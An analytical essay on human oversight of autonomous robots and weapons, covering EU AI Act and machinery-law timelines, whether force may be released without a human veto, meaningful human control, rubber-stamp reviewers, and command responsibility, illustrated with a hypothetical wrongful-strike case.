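The main requirements of the EU's 2024 AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These systems must record events automatically, and their users must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Users must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, override the system and bring it to a safe stop. Like the Machinery Regulation, the Act sets no response time.

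These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses on a special list, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists automatic logging and human oversight among the postponed duties. The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

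Under EU rules, whether a robot counts as high-risk depends on its task. The high-risk list includes systems that detect or identify people for border control, so a border robot's software for spotting people crossing would normally qualify, but a police drone that only follows a car might not. Since February 2025, the EU has separately banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people.

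| Robot in the EU | Machinery Regulation | AI Act's high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guard robot at a shopping centre | Yes, from 20 January 2027 | Similar design duties under machinery law by August 2028, if its AI qualifies |
| Ground robot built specially for police | No | Only for listed uses, such as identifying faces at a distance |
| Border robot that detects people | Depends on whether it was built for police purposes | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
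| Any robot used only for national security | Depends on its design | No |

The July amendment also stopped the AI Act's high-risk rules from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. For about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply, guard robots will have to meet its stopping rules but not the new AI requirements.

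The articles that the European Union tells the Commission to carry over include those on logging and on designing a system for human oversight, but not the one that requires users to appoint trained people to do the overseeing. A shopping centre could therefore put an untrained guard in charge of a robot designed for good supervision, unless workplace or national law prevents that.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly, and the maker can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Until then, a border agency could run an older robot without the required logs.

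The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. It does not exempt police work as such. But the boundary between policing and national security is uncertain when a robot that guards an airport against terrorists is also used to watch for thieves. The second use should bring the robot under the Act, so its operator cannot safely assume that the exemption will last.

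### Where are civil rules stricter?

European machinery law has stricter rules than the Pentagon's directive for when a radio link fails, and it sets how long some records must be kept. The proposed American drone rule would require the names of the people assigned to each flight, but the directive does not require units to name the person who released each weapon. Neither difference depends on secrecy or the needs of combat, so armed forces could adopt both rules for training flights and guard duty at home without helping an enemy.

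The law is also stricter about force in policing than in war. Police can generally use deadly force only against a serious and immediate threat, while soldiers may attack an enemy fighter who poses no threat at that moment. A police chief therefore cannot lawfully approve a category of people as targets in advance, the way a commander can approve a type of tank. A police robot would have to judge what a particular person was about to do, which no sensor measures directly.

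Military rules are stricter than police rules about approving a weapon before use. An American autonomous military weapon normally needs two senior reviews and realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. No federal law requires an equivalent review when a police department fits a weapon to a ground robot. In Europe, EU aviation law generally leaves police and border flights to national governments, and machinery law excludes aircraft. The rules on stopping and recording a police drone therefore depend on the country, unless the drone's AI performs a listed task.

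### How do private contractors complicate control?

A contractor may own the robot, run its software and store its data while a public agency remains responsible for its use. Frontex, the EU's border agency, has used contractors to fly large surveillance drones over the Mediterranean from Malta since 2021. If the agency decides which area a drone surveys and the company's crew controls the aircraft, their contract should name the one post that can end a flight at each moment, so that both sides know who it is. It should also let either side order a safe return.

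Under the proposed American rule, a drone operator could hire an automated data service to keep its drones away from other aircraft, according to the FAA. After a collision, an investigator might need the police department's flight record, the manufacturer's test data and the data service's software history. These records are useful together only if their timestamps agree and someone has the power to collect them all.

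Logs may be stored but still hard to obtain. The AI Act requires users to keep logs only if they control them, so a police force whose supplier stores everything may have none to produce. Under the July amendment, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain AI Act documents through the market regulator, which can demand them from the maker or the user. But this route does not cover a guard robot that counts as high-risk only because it is a machine.

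Public records law can help when an agency holds the data. In 2023 a California appeals court ruled in a newspaper publisher's case that Chula Vista could not withhold all its drone videos as investigative records. Some might show only a stranded motorist or a loose animal. The ruling protects investigations but lets the public see some of what the drones do. It would be much harder to apply to a private shopping centre, which is not normally subject to public records law. The company whose K5 hit the child in Stanford also held the robot's sensor data.

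An agency can prevent many of these problems before it signs a contract. It can require its own copy of every log, software to read the logs, and notice before any update that changes how the robots move or choose what to follow. It should also be able to stop the robots without going through the supplier's servers.

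## May force be released with no chance of a human veto, and who answers for it?

A supervisor in the loop must approve each use of force, while one on the loop can only veto it, that is, stop it before it takes effect. People on both sides of the dispute often treat approval and veto as the same, but an argument against requiring approval may not weaken the case for a veto.

### Would waiting for approval cost lives?

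When many drones attack at once, some may get through while a supervisor is still approving shots at the others. For this reason, The Cipher Brief argues that Ukraine's Octopus interceptor should not need approval for each intercept. It gives no casualty figures, but a hypothetical raid shows how the claim could be true.

Suppose a lone supervisor needs 15 seconds to approve each intercept, and so can approve 40 in ten minutes. Suppose also that every approved intercept succeeds, each drone that gets through kills 0.2 people on average, and an airliner with 150 people on board is nearby. The last column shows the extra risk to the airliner above which automatic firing would kill more people than it saves.

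| Drones in ten minutes | Drones that get through if each shot needs approval | Expected deaths | Extra risk to the airliner that cancels the benefit of automatic firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | Any |
| 42 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.3% |
| 70 | 30 | 6 | 4% |

The case for automatic firing therefore depends on the size of the raid and what else is in the air. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in February 2022, so automatic interception is easier to justify there than over a city with a working airport. The table also counts all deaths equally. Many philosophers think killing a passenger is worse than failing to save a resident, so they would accept less risk to the airliner.

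These sums support dropping the requirement that a supervisor approve each intercept, but not the supervisor's veto. A supervisor who no longer has to approve 70 intercepts can spend the ten minutes looking for the one that is wrong. Giving up the veto makes sense only when the radio link fails or the interceptor acts too quickly for anyone to stop it. In those cases, a strict veto requirement would let an enemy ground the interceptors by jamming them, and people in the city would die even though the veto would have protected hardly anyone.

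The Cipher Brief also points to the danger to soldiers. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. But operators can avoid this danger by controlling drones from further away, so the losses are a reason for autonomy only where jamming makes remote control unreliable.

### Can a person control a weapon that nobody can recall?

Campaigners for a treaty often demand "meaningful human control" over each attack. Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, argues in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* that a person can have such control even over a weapon that is off the loop. His argument has five steps:

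1. People control a machine if its effects follow from their choices and they could foreseeably have changed those effects by choosing differently.
2. They do not have to watch the machine or be able to interrupt it. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and an anti-tank mine may explode long after soldiers have laid it.
3. People who release an autonomous weapon can narrow what it might do by choosing its hardware, its area, its hours of operation and the features it looks for.
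4. If they understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do within those limits, it carries out their intentions.
5. They can therefore have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can recall.

Wood gives the example of a weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander could keep it away from building sites and farmland, or release it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving heavy machines. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon follows them. He thinks only the policy loop matters for control.

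His conditions are that the people involved act in good faith and understand the weapon, and that the weapon does not keep learning after release. He also says that showing such weapons can be controlled is not an argument for using them.

Control is quite easy to achieve under Wood's definition. He accepts that someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun, but uses that control negligently. A commander who knowingly sends the tank-hunting weapon near bulldozers likewise keeps control when it hits one. Control in this sense helps identify who is responsible for a strike, but does not show that releasing the weapon was right. Wood therefore responds better to the objection that nobody can be responsible than to the fear that the wrong person will die.

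Sari argues that a commander who lets a weapon find its own target cannot judge in advance whether the attack would be proportionate. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with its military advantage, and nobody can compare the two without knowing the actual target and its surroundings. A person could make the comparison after the weapon finds a target, but this would slow the attack and require a communications link. Software could attempt it, but present systems cannot make such judgements well. The weapon could also break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, but this would make it less useful.

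Of these solutions, only breaking off the attack suits a weapon that nobody can contact. It would work acceptably in a desert, where civilians are rare and easy to see, but not in a town, where the weapon would either abandon most attacks or fail to detect people inside buildings.

### Why keep a veto until the last moment?

After a weapon is launched, someone may learn that it should not strike. A ceasefire may begin, or another drone's camera may show children entering the target building. The weapon's own sensors may not detect either change, in which case a person can prevent the strike only if they can still send the weapon a command.

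Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The treaty does not ban artillery shells, even though nobody can recall them after firing. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while a munition that searches for half an hour leaves much more time for the facts to change.

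The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) starts from the premise that the user of such a weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. A commander must therefore judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits, and it wants a treaty to require effective supervision, timely intervention and a way to deactivate the weapon. The ICRC also mentions self-destruction or self-neutralisation "where necessary", so its proposal might allow some weapons to operate out of contact.

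According to the ICRC, human operators who can intervene already supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time. If so, most forces could accept a general requirement for such supervision without giving up much that they now use. They would have to give up more and more, however, as jamming pushes both sides in Ukraine towards drones that can finish an attack without an operator.

Some lawyers want more human control. In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, Elliot Winter of Newcastle University notes that authors use "intervention" to mean anything from the ability to cancel an attack to direct control at all times. He prefers the stricter end of that range because AI can reproduce its makers' biases, for example by treating every man of military age as a fighter. He acknowledges that others disagree, including Tim McFarland, who finds no rule in the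 laws of war that necessarily forbids relying on machines.

Bias is a strong reason to keep software from choosing people as targets, but it matters little when the target is an incoming missile. A human supervisor may not correct the bias, because the supervisor may share it or defer to the machine. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment often deferred to a robot that had no information to offer.

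### When is a veto false comfort?

A supervisor can have a working stop button but no sound basis for deciding when to press it. Another opinion article in The Cipher Brief presents this as a dilemma, because reviewers who redo the machine's analysis lose much of the benefit of using it, and there is little point in having reviewers who don't.

The article compares them to Microsoft's "digital escorts", whom ProPublica described in 2025. Engineers in China maintained American government computer systems, and escorts in the United States entered their changes. The escorts often did not understand the changes, so their presence satisfied the rules but offered little protection.

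The volume of work can have the same effect. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief, and people then validate the targets. At one target about every 50 seconds, ten analysts on duty at all times would have just over eight minutes for each. That is enough to look at an image again but probably not to investigate the intelligence behind it.

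In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, objects to the phrase "human in the loop" partly because it sets no minimum standard for what the person does. Whether someone is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on the loop if the task is keeping a distance from the car ahead. DiNapoli would ask instead how much control people have over the whole process, including the system's design.

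Wood reaches a similar conclusion by starting from the opposite case, in which a person does press the button. He thinks people who simply follow a program's recommendations have still handed over their will to it, and that they have less control than a commander who has thought carefully about the limits of a weapon nobody can call back.

A weak veto can still save lives, but it can do harm if the reviewer's presence reassures officials enough to accept a less accurate program. Suppose a program makes 10 wrong recommendations in every 1,000 and a reviewer catches 2 of them, leaving 8 wrong strikes. With a program that makes 20 wrong recommendations, a reviewer who still catches a fifth of them lets 16 wrong strikes go ahead, more than the 10 that the better program would cause with no reviewer.

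The Cipher Brief suggests treating an approval rate near 100% under heavy load as a warning sign, but it could also mean that the program is nearly always right and reviewers are correct to approve. Including known false targets in exercises would be a better test. A reviewer who approves 99% of all recommendations is still doing useful work if they reject 18 of 20 false ones, but not if they reject only 2.

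### Where do the positions part?

The disagreement arises partly because the sources discuss different weapons. Supporters of automatic interception mostly discuss drones and missiles, Wood's main example is a tank, and the ICRC's strongest objections concern weapons that target people.

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and proposed that the rest be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. A warship will almost certainly still be a military target in half an hour. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but not after they get off. A person's status can change even faster, because a fighter becomes protected as soon as he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight.

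Attacking only objects makes mistakes about people's status less likely but does not rule them out, because there are people inside tanks and warships. A crew may try to surrender while their tank still matches the target profile. An incoming drone with nobody on board is a much easier case.

The need for a possible human veto also depends on whether people can undo the effect. The Cipher Brief calls for separate rules for reversible and irreversible actions. A robot that follows a car by mistake can stop following it, but nobody can undo a death. Many actions fall in between. A robot can reopen a road it has blocked, but an ambulance it delayed may arrive too late. If one ambulance uses the road every five hours on average, a ten-minute blockage has about a 3% chance of delaying one. Such an action can go ahead without the chance of a veto only if someone will notice a mistake and correct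 it quickly.

Holding fire can also do irreversible harm, as when a missile hits a ship whose gun was waiting for a supervisor's approval. Reversibility is therefore a clear reason to wait when a guard robot sees an intruder and can safely retreat, but not when a missile is seconds away.

How well a commander can predict a weapon's behaviour depends on the weapon and the setting. Sari compares the Israeli Harpy with a hypothetical weapon based on Israel's SPICE-250 bomb. The Harpy searches an area for radar signals, compares them with a stored library and dives at a match, but breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. The hypothetical weapon searches for objects it has been trained to recognise by appearance. Air-defence radars transmit as part of their function, so a matching signal is good evidence that the target is military. An object's appearance is less direct evidence, and camouflage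 or an unusual lorry could mislead the weapon. However, the radar signal does not show the Harpy who is near the target.

Tests give direct evidence of how predictable a weapon is, but they cannot easily rule out rare errors. If a weapon makes no mistakes in 300 independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a mistake, and the result would hold only in conditions similar to those tested.

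The value of a veto depends on whether anyone could use it in time:

*wrong strikes prevented = strikes that new information shows to be wrong × share with a working link × share stopped in time*

Suppose a force launches 1,000 loitering munitions for half an hour each, and new information shows that 50 of them should not strike. If the link works for 70% of those 50, and the supervisor reacts in time in 80% of the cases where it works, the veto prevents 28 wrong strikes. Now suppose the force launches 1,000 interceptors against attacks that last 20 seconds. New information might show that one of them should not strike, and the supervisor might react in time only 30% of the time. With the same link, the veto would prevent about 0.2 wrong strikes on average. Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate this for a real weapon, although armed forces could collect many of them in exercises.

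Releasing an interceptor against uncrewed drones with no chance of a veto is therefore defensible if the airspace is well controlled and waiting would let the drones through. The case is much weaker for a weapon that hunts vehicles for half an hour, and there is no good case for one that selects people in a town. Wood is right that a commander might still control such a weapon, as he defines control, but the commander could not foresee which of those people would be legally protected when it struck.

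### What must a commander have known?

The UN human rights office raised concerns about accountability before the November 2026 conference, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The main legal tool for holding senior officers accountable is command responsibility, under which superiors can be guilty because of crimes their subordinates committed. An American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death on this basis in 1945.

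The International Criminal Court's statute has three main requirements for convicting a military commander over crimes committed by their forces: the commander must have had effective control over the forces, known or had reason to know about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

Courts have differed over the knowledge test. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a commander had reason to know if warning information was available, even if the commander had not read it, but that commanders had no general duty to look for such information. Judges at the International Criminal Court have suggested that "should have known" also covers commanders who negligently fail to find out.

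The difference matters for robots that keep detailed logs. Suppose a log shows that a robot has nearly fired on ambulances five times. If staff send the commander a summary, either court could treat that summary as a warning. If nobody searches the log, a commander who neglected to order a search would be more likely to be held responsible under the stricter test.

Command responsibility fits robots badly because it normally requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, which a robot cannot do. It could apply if a junior officer repeatedly released a robot into a crowded market and the officer's superior did nothing. A commander who personally releases a robot answers directly for that decision. But most war crimes require intent or at least recklessness, so a merely careless commander might face only military discipline or charges under national law.

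Extending the doctrine to treat weapons as subordinates would close part of this gap, but it could also punish commanders for faults they had no way to discover, unless courts kept a strict knowledge test.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for some deaths that autonomous weapons cause. The designers may have warned users about the weapon's limits. The commander did not choose the target and could not predict the weapon's choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. Other writers call this problem the "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias used for learning machines in 2004.

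Wood replies that present machines do not choose anything. They carry out processes that people started, so those people remain responsible for the results, including harms they knowingly risked. This argument is convincing when a weapon makes a known kind of mistake, such as confusing a bulldozer with a tank, but less so when it fails in a way that careful testing could not have revealed.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), deny that someone must be to blame for every death. People accept that a well-built bridge may occasionally fail without anyone being at fault. Simpson and Müller argue that the important question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, and that governments have a duty to regulate its design. But people who use a bridge generally benefit from it, while civilians in a war may bear the risk of an enemy's weapon and gain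 nothing.

Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violating the laws of war, even if no individual is found guilty. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should be liable for serious violations involving autonomous weapons even when no individual committed a crime. This would help victims' families and give governments a financial reason to buy safer weapons, but it would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to answer for the death.

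Another responsibility gap may be more common than the one Sparrow describes. If a designer, an official and a commander each make a small mistake, their mistakes together may kill someone even though none is serious enough to punish. Armed forces can reduce this problem by assigning each known risk to a named person before they use the weapon.

### Why does the operator so often take the blame?

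The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when a system they could barely control fails. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

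The Army board's call for a reprimand after the second Patriot shootdown of 2003 fits her description quite well, because a confusing design and poor training had made the officer's mistake likely. The Cipher Brief similarly warns that a nominal reviewer gives institutions someone to blame afterwards. It argues for placing more of the responsibility on developers, testers, commanders and the officials who approved the system.

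Blaming the operator is sometimes fair. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's safety driver had been looking at her phone, and American investigators concluded that she would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. They also criticised Uber's safety practices. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

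An operator deserves serious blame only if they had enough time, useful information, the authority to intervene and a working control. The Uber driver probably had all four, although Uber had given her a monotonous job that people do badly. The supervisor of a gun whose shells arrive in two seconds does not have enough time.

### Tracing one wrongful strike

Suppose a commander releases a tank-hunting munition at 13:45 to search an area of 20 square kilometres for half an hour. At 14:05 it hits a bulldozer and kills two civilians repairing a road. The supplier's tests had shown that the munition mistakes one bulldozer in five for a tank. An official had approved it only for areas without construction machinery. At 13:20, headquarters had received a message that roadworks would start in the area at 14:00. The supervisor saw the bulldozer on a screen for 3 seconds but needed 8 to send a stop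 command.

| Person | What matters | What a record could prove | What it could not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Whether the supplier disclosed the fault | The test results and the date the supplier sent them | Whether a better design was practical |
| Approving official | Whether the limit on construction areas reached the unit | The text of the approval and who received it | Whether the official understood the risk |
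| Commander | Whether the commander knew about the roadworks | That someone opened the message on the commander's account at 13:31, before the release | Whether the commander read it carefully |
| Supervisor | Whether there was time to stop the strike | That the bulldozer appeared for 3 seconds, and whether the link worked | Whether the supervisor recognised it |

If the record looks like this and the approval reached the unit, the commander has the most to answer for. The commander had the warning about bulldozers and the news that one was coming, and could have shortened the mission or excluded the road. Proving a war crime would still be hard if the commander had forgotten the message. The commander's superior might face command responsibility only if the commander had committed a crime that the superior knew or should have known about.

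Different entries would shift the responsibility. If the official had left the limit out of the approval sent to the unit, the commander could not have known that bulldozers were a special danger. If the supplier had hidden the test results, both the official and the commander would have relied on false information. American courts can protect a military supplier from lawsuits over a design that the government approved. To qualify, the supplier must have warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not, so a dated copy of the test report could decide such a case.

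The supervisor could not have prevented the strike and should not take the blame for it. That would change if the bulldozer had been on the screen for 30 seconds with a working link, because the record would show that the supervisor had time to stop the strike. Investigators would still need to ask how many other screens the supervisor was watching.

If instead nobody had reported the roadworks, the tests had revealed no problem with bulldozers, and everyone had followed sensible procedures, there might be no guilty person and no violation of the laws of war. The state could still pay the families voluntarily, and it should suspend use of the munition until engineers understand the error.

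Investigators who rely only on the weapon's log may focus on the supervisor. The log would show in detail what the supervisor did in the last few seconds before the weapon fired, but not the designer's choices over several years or the meeting at which officials accepted the risk. Keeping the test reports, the approval and its limits with the log would make it harder to blame the supervisor for other people's decisions.
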